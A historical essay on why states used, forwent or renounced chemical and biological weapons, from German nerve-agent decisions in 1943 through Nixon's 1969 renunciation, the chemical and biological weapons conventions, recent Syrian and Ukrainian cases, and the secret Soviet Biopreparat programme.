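Germany had better chemical weapons than any other country but did not know it was ahead. Its chemists had discovered the first nerve agents, tabun and sarin, while looking for insecticides in the late 1930s, and the Allies had nothing comparable. Von Hippel recounts that Hitler met Albert Speer, the minister of armaments, and the chemist Otto Ambros in May 1943 to discuss using gas against the advancing Soviet army. Ambros advised against it because the Allies could make more gas. Hitler replied that this might be true of the older gases, but that Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros persuaded him that the Allies also knew about tabun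 and could outproduce Germany in nerve agents too.

Ambros was wrong, possibly because American scientific journals had stopped publishing work on related chemicals. The censors were protecting research on DDT, an insecticide the Germans already knew about. If von Hippel is right about the reason, Germany refrained from using its most powerful gas partly because it misread American censorship of insecticide research.

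Other considerations also weighed against using gas. Mustard gas had temporarily blinded Hitler in 1918. Allied bombing was straining German factories and railways, and German experts judged that gas would add little to the terror and destruction that the V-weapons already caused. Even so, Joseph Goebbels, Martin Bormann and Robert Ley, all in Hitler's inner circle, urged him to use the nerve agents. By the time Germany was desperate, the Allies controlled the air over its cities and could have retaliated on a scale it could not match.

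Keeping gas ready for retaliation was itself dangerous. In December 1943 German bombers raided the Italian port of Bari and set fire to an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas bombs. Von Hippel reports at least 617 military casualties from the gas, including 83 deaths, and an unknown number of civilian casualties. Doctors did not know at first what they were treating. When the news leaked, the Allied command announced that it would not use gas unless the enemy did so first. Neither side responded with gas, although rumours could easily have led people to believe that the accident was a gas attack.

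### The American studies of 1945

Roosevelt opposed using gas except in retaliation, even while his administration oversaw the largest expansion of chemical weapons production in American history (Mauroni 2014, *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*). In June 1943 he said publicly that the United States would never use gas first. He died in April 1945, as American troops on Okinawa were fighting through caves and tunnels and the army was planning to invade Japan.

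On 29 May General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, raised the use of gas with Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Marshall thought gas might overcome the last pockets of Japanese resistance with fewer American deaths, and considered it no less humane than phosphorus or flamethrowers. The Chemical Warfare Service tested gas against fortified caves in Utah and studied how to use it in the invasion. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, objected that Roosevelt had given his word. In a Gallup poll that June, about 40 percent of Americans approved of gassing the Japanese if it would save American lives, and about half opposed it.

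President Truman had used the atomic bomb twice but had not decided whether to use gas when Japan surrendered in August, about eleven weeks before the planned invasion.

### Deterrence, military culture and taboo

Three explanations have dominated the debate over why the main belligerents did not use gas against one another. The historian John Ellis van Courtland Moon, in *Chemical Weapons and Deterrence* (1984), gives most weight to the fear of retaliation, which was stronger because each side felt unprepared and tended to overestimate the other. Legro argues that officers who saw gas as foreign to their way of fighting neglected the stocks and training it needed, so leaders who asked for it had no attractive option. The political scientist Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), credits the taboo on gas and traces it to the Hague conference of 1899, where governments banned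 gas shells before any army had a useful one.

| Decision | Could the enemy reply with gas? | What happened | Account that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Italy used gas | Deterrence |
| Japan in China | No | Japan used gas | Deterrence |
| Britain facing invasion, 1940 | Yes | Britain prepared for first use, but no invasion came | None of the three |
| Germany, 1943 | Yes, though not with nerve agents | Hitler held back | Deterrence, helped by a false belief |
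| Britain, 1944 | Yes | The chiefs of staff advised against it | Deterrence and military culture |
| United States against Japan, 1945 | Only weakly | The army studied gas, and the war ended first | Military culture and taboo, but the evidence is thin |

Deterrence accounts best for whom each state attacked and whom it spared. Italy gassed Ethiopians but not British troops a few years later, and Japan used gas against Chinese forces but not American ones. Price can explain part of this pattern, because the idea that "civilised" nations did not gas each other gave weaker protection to people whom Europeans did not regard as civilised. But that does not explain why Hitler, who regarded Slavs as subhuman and was fighting a war of extermination in the east, did not use gas on the Soviet front. Deterrence fits that decision better, since his conversation with Ambros was about Allied production.

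Legro's account is strongest in explaining why the mutual restraint on bombing cities collapsed within a year while the restraint on gas lasted until 1945. Deterrence struggles to explain this difference, because both sides could retaliate with ordinary bombs as well as with gas. The RAF had built its doctrine around bombing the enemy's homeland, but no major service had built one around gas. However, the head of the British army proposed gassing the beaches, so soldiers' distaste for gas gave way under the threat of invasion. The chiefs' 1944 refusal is also ambiguous, because a staff that disliked gas would have looked for military reasons against it, but the reasons they gave were good ones.

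Churchill's and Marshall's writings show little sign of a taboo against gas, and Churchill openly mocked the idea. But he expected resistance from "parsons" and "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists", and Leahy cited a public promise. The taboo also showed in the procedure for using gas. Mauroni observes that no one expected chemical weapons in ordinary combat without a deliberate political decision to escalate. A commander could order an incendiary raid as routine, while a decision to use gas had to go to the head of government, which left time for fear of retaliation and doubts about its usefulness to affect the outcome. On the best reading of the evidence, deterrence was the main restraint in Europe, and the taboo and military habits made gas use easier to deter. The war with Japan does not settle how well the taboo and those habits would have held without deterrence.

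The American policy of using gas only in retaliation did not last. In the 1950s President Eisenhower allowed commanders to plan for using chemical weapons in a general war, and not only in retaliation, subject to the president's approval. Mauroni argues that both superpowers kept large chemical arsenals alongside their nuclear ones because each expected gas to change the course of a major war and wanted to deter the other from using it.

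### Herbicides and the bargain with the Senate

From 1962 to 1971, American aircraft sprayed more than 70 million litres of herbicide over South Vietnam to clear forest along roads and around bases and to destroy crops. Britain had sprayed crops in Malaya in the 1950s, on a much smaller scale. Unlike gas, herbicides were already in wide military use when the United States decided to renounce them, and the enemy had no aircraft with which to retaliate in kind.

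Nixon wanted to keep the chemical arsenal as a deterrent, but in November 1969 he renounced the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons. The *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) states that the renunciation did not cover herbicides or riot control agents such as tear gas. The administration took the same view of the Geneva Protocol, which it sent to the Senate in August 1970. Most other governments disagreed. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly had voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, that the Protocol covered chemicals directed at plants as well as at people and animals.

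The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings in 1971 and then declined to move the treaty forward unless Nixon reconsidered the exemption. Leaving the Protocol unratified was awkward for a government that wanted to promote other limits on chemical and biological weapons, but the Pentagon did not want a legal ruling that its conduct in Vietnam had broken an international rule.

Meanwhile the case for herbicides was getting weaker. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the Pentagon, had found in 1967 that crop destruction hurt Vietnamese farmers far more than it hurt the guerrillas. In April 1970 the government suspended the use of Agent Orange, the most heavily used mixture, after studies linked one of its ingredients to birth defects in animals. According to the *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Program* (1971), officials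 were reassessing the military value of herbicides, the National Academy of Sciences was to study their effects on people and the environment, and Nixon had ordered a review of US policy on their use in wars after Vietnam.

The deadlock ended in December 1974, when Fred Iklé, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the committee that President Ford would keep the government's legal reading of the Protocol but renounce most uses of these chemicals as national policy. Iklé added that a later president who reversed the policy would be acting against the history of the Senate's consent. The Senate approved the Protocol within a week, without a dissenting vote.

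Ford (1975), in *Executive Order 11850*, carried out the bargain. It confined the first use of herbicides in war to controlling vegetation inside American bases and around their immediate defensive perimeters. The rules for riot control agents were looser. American forces could use them first "in defensive military modes to save lives", with these examples:

- controlling riots in areas under direct American control, including riots by prisoners of war;
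- dealing with attackers who use civilians as a screen;
- rescuing downed aircrews and passengers, and escaping prisoners;
- protecting convoys behind the front from rioters, terrorists and paramilitary groups.

The version issued by the White House (1975) also requires the Secretary of Defense to prevent any use in war without the president's advance approval.

The Senate had used a treaty to win a concession that the treaty, as the White House read it, did not require. Without that pressure, Ford would have had little reason to issue the order. But the military gave up little. The war was ending, crop destruction had a poor record, and the order still allowed clearing the ground around bases, one of the uses the armed forces most wanted to keep. Fear of retaliation played no visible part. The order has long outlasted the circumstances that produced it. When the Senate approved the Chemical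 Weapons Convention in 1997, it did so on the condition that the president not alter or eliminate the order. The senators of 1997 were protecting the order's exceptions for tear gas, which their predecessors had accepted only as part of a compromise.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Geneva Protocol left states free to own gas, and Iraq used it on a large scale against Iran in the 1980s and killed thousands of Kurds with it in the town of Halabja in 1988. In 1991 Iraq did not use gas against the American-led coalition that drove it out of Kuwait and had ample means to punish it. Governments had been negotiating a complete ban for years, and the end of the Cold War made one possible. President Reagan had persuaded Congress to restart production of chemical weapons, but Mauroni records that his successor, George H. W. Bush, cancelled the programme in anticipation of the treaty.

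The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in 1997. It forbids parties to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and allows no reservations, so parties no longer have the right to retaliate in kind. Article I also bans riot control agents as a "method of warfare", though police may still use them. Herbicides appear only in the preamble, which recognises that existing agreements and international law prohibit their use as a method of warfare. The treaty does not define "method of warfare", and the United States maintains that it does not prohibit the uses allowed by Ford's order.

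The treaty also set up a body to check compliance, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Each party must declare its weapons and the factories that made them, and inspectors watch their destruction. Inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants, because many of the chemicals used to make weapons also have peaceful uses. If one party suspects another of hiding something, it can demand an inspection at short notice anywhere on that party's territory, but no government has ever done so.

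The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties. Those that declared stockpiles owned more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents in total. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017, and the United States finished in July 2023, 16 years after the convention's original deadline. The convention was not the only cause, because Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the older American weapons in 1985 as part of a deal to produce new ones. India is better evidence of the convention's effect. It had denied having chemical weapons, but after joining it declared a stockpile and destroyed it under inspection by 2009. Downs and colleagues would call the convention a deep agreement, since it obliged parties to destroy expensive weapons and open their factories to inspectors. Most parties complied.

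### Syria and Ukraine

Syria joined the convention in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Russia and the United States had pressed it to join, and it wanted to avert air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Inspectors oversaw the removal and destruction of the stockpile Assad's government declared, but the government had not declared everything, and the attacks continued. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights after the OPCW found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine. It was the first time any member had lost those rights, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapon materials*, which also reports the findings.

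The OPCW had said for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but it could not find or seize what Assad was hiding until his government fell in December 2024. In May 2026 the new authorities located remnants of the secret programme. The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting, lists an additional production site and a chemical used in making nerve agents among the later finds. That August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under OPCW verification since 2014. In November the Syrian state news agency reported the destruction of a first chemical missile (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026). Assad's Syria is a case of evasion rather than forgoing, because the government kept part of its arsenal hidden when it gave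 up the declared part to escape a military attack.

The charges against Russia mostly concern tear gas. In May 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using riot control agents as a method of warfare in Ukraine, and also chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. The State Department said the Russian forces probably wanted to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of fortified positions, according to the South China Morning Post's *Ukraine war*. If so, the motive bears on the old dispute about whether gas is useful in modern war. Both sides have been dug in along a largely static front, and even an irritant can force soldiers into the open, where other weapons can reach them. The Kremlin called the accusation baseless.

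OPCW laboratories have since confirmed that samples from the front contained CS, a common tear gas. The French Foreign Ministry's *Ukraine* (2025) dates three confirmed incidents in the Dnipropetrovsk region to October 2024. Ukraine told the OPCW that it had recorded 9,905 cases of munitions containing hazardous chemicals between February 2023 and June 2025, and that 2,591 service members had sought medical care (Ukraine, 2025). By November 2026 its count had reached about 14,000 cases, and about 3,000 people had needed medical attention. These totals are Ukraine's own, and the OPCW has tested samples from only a few of the incidents.

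Confirming that someone used tear gas is easier than proving who did. On 17 November 2026, Ukraine circulated its investigation of a September 2024 attack. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026), it was the first to tie the CS tear gas to Russian forces, and it relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that shows a grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. The OPCW confirmed that the investigation's method met its technical standards, which does not amount to endorsing the conclusion. Russia's envoy said the report rested on a fabricated post, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (2026). Russia has also accused Ukraine of using toxic chemicals, and *莫斯科正在与禁化武组织积极开展合作以调查乌方使用有毒物质的情况* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, describes Russia's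 request for OPCW experts to help investigate.

Most of the reported violations involve tear gas, the kind of chemical on which the prohibition has always been least clear. Governments argued over whether the Geneva Protocol covered it, Ford's order kept several military uses, and police forces everywhere stock it. The convention plainly forbids dropping tear gas into a trench, but a government can expect a milder reaction to it than to sarin, and the reaction so far has been mild. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council in 2023 but remains a member of the organisation. On 25 November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked for the OPCW's own procedures to be used to identify the perpetrators (Fenbert, 2026, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents*).

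## The United States gives up biological weapons, 1969 to 1970

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and the first use of lethal and incapacitating gas. The United States kept its gas for retaliation, but it would dispose of its biological weapons and would not use them even if an enemy used them first. No treaty required this. The United States had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans owning such weapons, did not open for signature until 1972. Wampler (2001) observes in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* that Nixon and Kissinger, his national security adviser, both left the decision out of their memoirs. The government has since declassified staff papers and minutes from most stages of the debate.

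### The programme and the scandals

The United States had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War, mainly at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and had a production plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas. The weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker describes a large and sophisticated arsenal in *Biological warfare*, his Issues in Science and Technology review of Ed Regis's history of the programme. By the late 1960s it included two lethal microbes, three meant to incapacitate, and two toxins, which are poisons that living organisms produce.

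Officials at the time described a smaller stockpile, which General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, measured in pounds rather than tons. The whole programme cost $36.4 million a year, according to *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents*, and most of that went on research. Biological agents decay, so the army had to keep replacing them, and in August 1969 it paused replacement until the government settled its policy. The United States was therefore giving up a factory and expertise more than a stockpile. Wheeler said the Pine Bluff plant could start production within 30 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two to three years.

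The United States had no clear policy on what its biological weapons were for. In 1966 the Secretary of Defense wrote that the president did not expect to authorise lethal biological weapons before an enemy used them, but might authorise incapacitating ones "in certain situations of national urgency". Nixon recalled that in his eight years on the National Security Council under Eisenhower, officials had treated any appraisal of these weapons as taboo.

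The scandals that prompted the policy review mostly involved chemicals. In 1968 an open-air test of nerve gas at Dugway in Utah went wrong and killed thousands of sheep. The army had been dumping old chemical munitions at sea, and its use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam was drawing criticism at home and abroad. Members of Congress had begun to propose restrictions. Laird, the Secretary of Defense, expected the criticism to grow, so on 30 April 1969 he asked Kissinger for an immediate review. Nixon ordered one in May.

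### The review

Laird followed the study closely, but his department delayed it. The Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a State Department guide to the papers, shows that Kissinger extended the deadline to October while the other agencies waited for the Pentagon. Within the Pentagon, Laird's office then recommended keeping only research for defence, but the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the weapons.

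A panel of the president's science advisers had recommended that summer that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, the chief science adviser, endorsed this advice in a memorandum to Kissinger on 22 October. He also urged wide publicity for any renunciation, to counter what he called a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" about American policy.

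The staff of the National Security Council summed up the military case for a meeting of senior officials on 30 October. They wrote that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility" and gave three reasons:

- **Unreliability.** Nobody could predict the effects with confidence or be sure of confining them to the target.
- **Redundancy.** In an all-out war the United States would be using nuclear weapons, and disease would probably add nothing.
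- **Delay.** A government would first have to notice that an outbreak was an attack, then deliver its own, and then wait for the enemy's population to fall ill.

The staff thought incapacitating agents had no value for deterrence or retaliation. The agents might help a country that used them first against an unprepared enemy that could not escalate, but a policy of first use would do serious political damage.

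Officials considered whether the United States should keep a full capability, keep only incapacitating weapons, continue research for both attack and defence, or limit itself to defensive research. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs preferred the last option.

### The Joint Chiefs' case

Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy defended the weapons at the October meeting. Kissinger asked him why the United States would need biological weapons if it was already using nuclear ones in a war. Vannoy replied that it would depend on how much destruction was wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example, according to the National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969). Kissinger then asked how anyone could be sure that an epidemic there would not spread to Eastern Europe, and Vannoy said the population could be prepared.

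In Vannoy's other scenario, American forces wanted to capture an island without destroying it, and could do so by making the defenders too ill to fight. He admitted that some people would die, possibly children, the elderly and those already sick. Vincent McRae, from DuBridge's office, said there was little data on how well the weapons would work even on an island. At a later meeting Kissinger said of the incapacitants that "what we have is lethal to anyone without two nurses".

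The Chiefs had better arguments than these. The programme was a cheap hedge that would take years to rebuild, and American intelligence could not find out what the Soviet Union had. Vannoy pointed out that if the superpowers agreed to strict limits on nuclear weapons, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological arsenal with nothing to match it. This answered the claim that nuclear weapons made biological ones dispensable, since nuclear weapons can be a substitute only while a state has them and is willing to use them. Wheeler added that responding to a biological attack with nuclear weapons would risk a nuclear war.

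Nixon chaired a meeting of the National Security Council on 18 November. According to the minutes, which Mauroni reprints, Wheeler opened by saying that the Joint Chiefs believed the country must keep its stockpile and its ability to produce more. DuBridge doubted that the weapons had much value for retaliation, because the illness might take two weeks to appear and the reply another two. Wheeler did not press the point. He said the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones and would like a minimal research programme "pointed to defense". Laird proposed renouncing biological warfare outright, and William Rogers, the Secretary of State, said there was not really much disagreement.

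Only the Joint Chiefs formally opposed giving up biological weapons, and they gave way within a single meeting. They conceded just as readily over rainmaking a few years later.

### Nixon's reasons

The main reason for giving up biological weapons was their low military utility. It appears throughout the staff papers and Kissinger's advice to the president, and it explains why the armed forces did not oppose the decision. Nuclear weapons were a large part of the argument, but they cannot have been all of it, because Nixon kept gas even though the same argument applied to it. Officials said nuclear weapons were enough to deter a chemical attack, and Kissinger thought it inconceivable that the United States would rely on gas if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. But gas works quickly enough to affect a battle, and retaliating with it forces an enemy who has used gas to fight in protective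 clothing too. Biological weapons did neither, so the United States had no use for them between conventional and nuclear war.

A second reason was to keep others from acquiring a cheap weapon of mass killing. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had been making this argument since 1963, when he was a consultant for the government's new arms control agency. On a visit to Fort Detrick, he asked why the army was making anthrax, and an officer told him it would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs. Meselson recalls in the Statecraft interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that he concluded the low cost was why the United States should not want it. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most other countries could not, so it benefited from keeping mass destruction expensive.

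Meselson knew Kissinger from Harvard. After Nixon's election they met by chance at Boston airport, where Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson sent him papers. In the October meeting Kissinger asked whether countries could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, and everyone agreed they could. The interagency report also warned that a state with even a limited industrial base could make crude weapons at little expense.

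It is hard to tell how much this mattered to Nixon. Kissinger did not mention it in his options paper for the president, and according to the minutes, nobody raised it on 18 November. But it gave the United States a strategic reason to want other countries to follow its example, which the weapon's limited usefulness to American forces did not.

Nixon's interest in publicity is much better documented. He told the council that "the public relations aspect is very important" and asked for a positive statement that would show leadership while protecting national security. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon presented the decision as a step towards peace. The next day, according to Wampler, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved it. But good publicity only made the decision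 more attractive. Nixon wanted to keep using tear gas in Vietnam, and he did not give it up even though its use there was unpopular abroad.

The renunciation also helped to protect the weapons the armed forces valued more. Laird complained to the council that "people who are against biological warfare also go against chemical warfare", although the country needed chemical weapons for deterrence. He wanted officials to stop speaking of the two together. The first point of the formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), replaced the term "chemical and biological warfare" with two separate ones, the Chemical Warfare Program and the Biological Research Program. Tucker suggests that Nixon may also have hoped to deflect criticism of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, an inference that fits Nixon's exemption of both. If the renunciation was meant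 to shield the chemical arsenal, it largely failed. Mauroni writes that Congress kept treating the two kinds of weapon as one subject, which made it much harder to modernise the chemical ones.

### The toxin question

Nixon did not say whether his announcement covered toxins. Toxins come from living organisms, but they are chemicals, so they do not reproduce and the illness they cause does not spread from person to person. The United States could stockpile them for retaliation if they counted as chemical weapons, but Nixon had just given them up if they counted as biological. At the end of December Kissinger ordered another study.

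Officials met to discuss toxins on 29 January 1970, and Kissinger began by asking what a toxin was. The military case for keeping them was weak. McRae explained that masks gave good protection, so toxins would mostly help whoever attacked first, which the United States had promised not to do. Vannoy thought toxins might prove to be "the best thing we have", but conceded that the armed forces knew little about them and did not give them high priority. The stocks were small and existed mainly for research.

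Kissinger's group settled on three options. The government could reserve the right to make toxins by any method, reserve the right to make them only by chemical synthesis, or keep only defensive research. Meselson remembers the Joint Chiefs supporting the first, Laird the second and the State Department the third.

The first option was politically flawed. Nobody had yet synthesised a toxin of military interest, so the army would have to grow bacteria in the kind of plant that Nixon had just promised to do without. McRae warned of "getting into biological production by the back door". Frank Shakespeare, who ran the agency that handled American publicity abroad, thought the option would undercut the entire effect of the president's statement. Kissinger feared that critics would accuse the White House of a "grandstand play".

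The second option avoided using bacteria but depended on a distinction that few outsiders would accept. A synthetic toxin would be the same substance as the natural one, so a foreign government would have only American assurances about how the army had made it. According to Meselson, Kissinger nevertheless recommended this option, perhaps to avoid a quarrel with Laird.

Nixon decided at Key Biscayne, Florida, to renounce toxins however they were made, and the White House announced the decision on 14 February. Meselson had written a paper, "What Policy for Toxins?", which the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* dates to January 1970. One section, on the president's authority and credibility, borrowed a *Washington Post* editorial writer's question about how the president could renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism. Meselson says Kissinger later told him that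 this section was the only thing that had mattered to Nixon.

Statecraft goes further and credits Meselson alone with the decision, which overstates his role. The story comes from an interview decades later in which Meselson misremembers some details. For instance, he credits Ronald Reagan with proposing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Nixon signed in 1972. Kissinger's own group had also discussed the damage to the president's credibility at length before the decision. Meselson's paper may well have tipped the choice from the second option to the third, but the argument already had support inside the government. The widest renunciation also had the fewest drawbacks. The armed forces gave up a weapon they had barely studied, and any exception would have made the November announcement look like a trick.

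### Were the weapons useless?

Nixon told the public that biological warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. Tucker calls these reasons "demonstrably false". The army had run large field trials, including a series of 20 night-time tests in the Pacific in 1964 that exposed caged monkeys on boats to infectious bacteria. According to Tucker, the trials showed that the agents behaved fairly predictably in a wide range of conditions and that an attack on a whole city's population was feasible. The American weapons also could not have started a global epidemic, because none of the diseases in the arsenal spread from person to person.

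The secret papers partly support Tucker. According to a footnote in the interagency report, testing indicated that the weapons' effects could be controlled except in a strategic attack. When Kissinger asked how effective the weapons were, Vannoy said they would be highly effective against civilians, and the minutes record no one contradicting him.

However, a trial on monkeys at sea could not show how people in a city would respond or what an enemy government would do next. McRae and DuBridge both stressed how uncertain the effects on people were. The trials are good evidence that the weapons could have killed a great many people, but they did not solve the problem of delay or show that the weapons could destroy any target the United States could not already destroy.

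A poor country with no nuclear weapons and a powerful enemy might have gained much more than the United States from a weapon that could threaten a city. This is why Tucker describes the renunciation as a "(misleading) political message". By giving up biological weapons, Nixon suggested to other governments that these weapons had little military value and were not worth the effort, although the trials had indicated that they could kill on a large scale.

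That reading fits Meselson's argument, which was based on the assumption that the weapons were cheap and would work. If they had been useless to everyone, Washington would have had little reason to worry about who else acquired them. But Tucker is inferring a motive, and the officials who said in secret that the weapons were unreliable had no foreign audience to mislead. Their doubts seem to have been genuine.

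### Renunciation before a treaty

Nixon's announcement allows an unusually clean comparison because it covered both chemical and biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of both in war, critics condemned them together, and officials argued that nuclear weapons could deter attacks with either. The Joint Chiefs would fight only for chemical weapons, and Nixon kept those while giving up biological weapons. This is strong evidence that military utility determined which weapons he gave up.

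The other explanations are weaker. The weapons were cheap, which the Chiefs gave as a reason to keep them. Fear of retaliation played little part, because American intelligence on Soviet biological weapons was too poor to show what there was to fear. The CIA's representative told the October meeting that the evidence was ambiguous at best. The decision did not depend on reciprocity, since Nixon asked for nothing in return. He was willing to act alone because he thought nuclear weapons would deter a Soviet attack even if the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons.

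Moral objections seldom appear in the minutes. Kissinger did ask whether the United States would refuse on moral grounds to use biological weapons first, even if it could conceal the attack. Ronald Spiers of the State Department replied that he could imagine using them first in some circumstances, though probably alongside nuclear weapons. Moral objections affected the decision indirectly, through politics. Kissinger's staff called the political consequences of keeping a full arsenal "unacceptable", and the arsenal had those consequences because so many people found the weapons repugnant. This counted against biological weapons, which had little military value, but it was not enough to make Nixon give up gas.

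A proposed treaty helped force Nixon to make a decision, though no existing treaty obliged him to act. Britain had put forward a draft ban on biological weapons in July 1969. Only Canada had supported it, partly because most governments wanted to deal with chemical weapons at the same time. Charles Yost, the American ambassador to the United Nations, warned Kissinger that the American delegation would struggle without a settled position.

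The decision to renounce the weapons then removed the main American objection to the treaty, that nobody could verify it. Vannoy said the United States could not tell whether a country was able to produce biological weapons unless inspectors visited the sites. But officials reasoned in the interagency report that if the United States was stopping anyway, an unverifiable treaty would leave it no less secure than no treaty, and might restrain others. The United States could accept weak verification because it had already decided it did not need the weapon. A government that still valued the weapon would have had more reason to insist on inspections, or to cheat.

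### The exception for defensive research

Nixon's order confined American work to defence, such as vaccines and safety measures, but allowed research into the "offensive aspects" of biological agents where this was necessary to determine what defences the country needed. The Joint Chiefs had argued that defensive research was impossible without some offensive work, and the other agencies largely agreed. McRae proposed drawing the line at engineering, so that scientists could study an agent but not develop the means to mass-produce or deliver it, although defence and attack would still rely on much of the same knowledge.

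At first the exception also made the decision easier to reverse. The National Security Council's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* noted that with a research base and the existing plant kept ready, the country could quickly resume making weapons. That became harder as the government carried out the order. By January 1970 Fort Detrick had cut its research by about a third, and in 1971 the government handed the Pine Bluff plant to the health department, which turned it into a toxicology centre.

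Nixon's order was not enough to make the whole government comply. In 1975 Senate investigators revealed that the CIA had violated it by keeping a small stock of biological agents and toxins. Foreign governments were even less able to check compliance. During the toxin review, Kissinger asked whether the other side would be able to tell that the United States was doing only defensive research. Vannoy answered that it could not without fairly full inspections, and the order did not provide for any.

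## The Soviet Union signs the biological weapons ban and expands its programme

The Biological Weapons Convention was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. It opened for signature in April 1972 in London, Moscow and Washington, the capitals of its depositaries, the governments that keep a treaty's official records. Nixon had given up US biological weapons before any treaty required it, but the Soviet government signed the convention after approving a large expansion of its own programme, which it kept going in secret for about twenty years.

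### What the convention forbids

The Soviet Union at first opposed Britain's proposal to ban biological weapons separately from chemical ones, but it changed its position in 1971 and negotiated the final text with the United States. Under Article I, parties agree "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The article also covers equipment for using them as weapons. Article II requires parties to destroy what they have or divert it to peaceful purposes. The words "in any circumstances" rule out keeping a stock for retaliation, which many governments had insisted on under the Geneva Protocol.

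The convention bans biological agents according to their intended use and does not list forbidden microbes. Hospitals need dangerous bacteria to diagnose disease, vaccine makers grow them in quantity, and defensive laboratories need samples to test masks and treatments. A list of forbidden agents would have hindered this work, and new discoveries would soon have made the list obsolete. However, the convention sets no permitted amounts, so whether a stock is lawful depends largely on what its owner intends to do with it.

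The convention also does not provide for inspections. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) records that American and Soviet negotiators removed the on-site verification provisions and a ban on research from the British draft. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspections on its territory, and the United States had less reason to insist on them because it was giving up the weapons anyway. A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

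### A weapons programme under civilian cover

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since about 1928. Leitenberg dates the decision to expand the programme to the end of 1971. Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the programme with him, puts it some time between 1969 and 1971 in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* (2016). The date is uncertain because the Soviet papers on the decision are still secret, and the scientists who later talked had not been senior enough to take part in it.

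According to Zilinskas, a top-secret order in 1971 gave military biotechnology high priority and called for a new organisation, Biopreparat, which the government set up in 1974. Biopreparat looked like a civilian enterprise that made medicines and vaccines, but it answered to a directorate of the armed forces' General Staff. A second order in 1974 promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. The cover story was believable because the Soviet Union had a large civilian biotechnology industry.

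The programme was far larger than the American one had ever been. The United States had one main laboratory and one production plant, while Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 Soviet research, development and production sites under Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, as well as a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Biopreparat alone employed an estimated 30,000 to 40,000 people. At least seven or eight of the Soviet sites were reserve factories, which would start making weapons only if the government expected a major war. In peacetime, a visitor to these factories might have found only things that a vaccine maker would also need.

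Officials classified the programme more strictly than the nuclear one. Zilinskas explains that nuclear weapons were legal, while the new convention was about to make this programme illegal.

### Sverdlovsk, the defectors and Yeltsin

In April 1979 at least 68 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. The spores had escaped from a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and did so again when the United States asked for an explanation in 1980. The convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. Some Western scientists found the official account plausible, among them Matthew Meselson, who had helped persuade Nixon to give up toxins. In 1992 Meselson led a team to the city, mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak, and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound.

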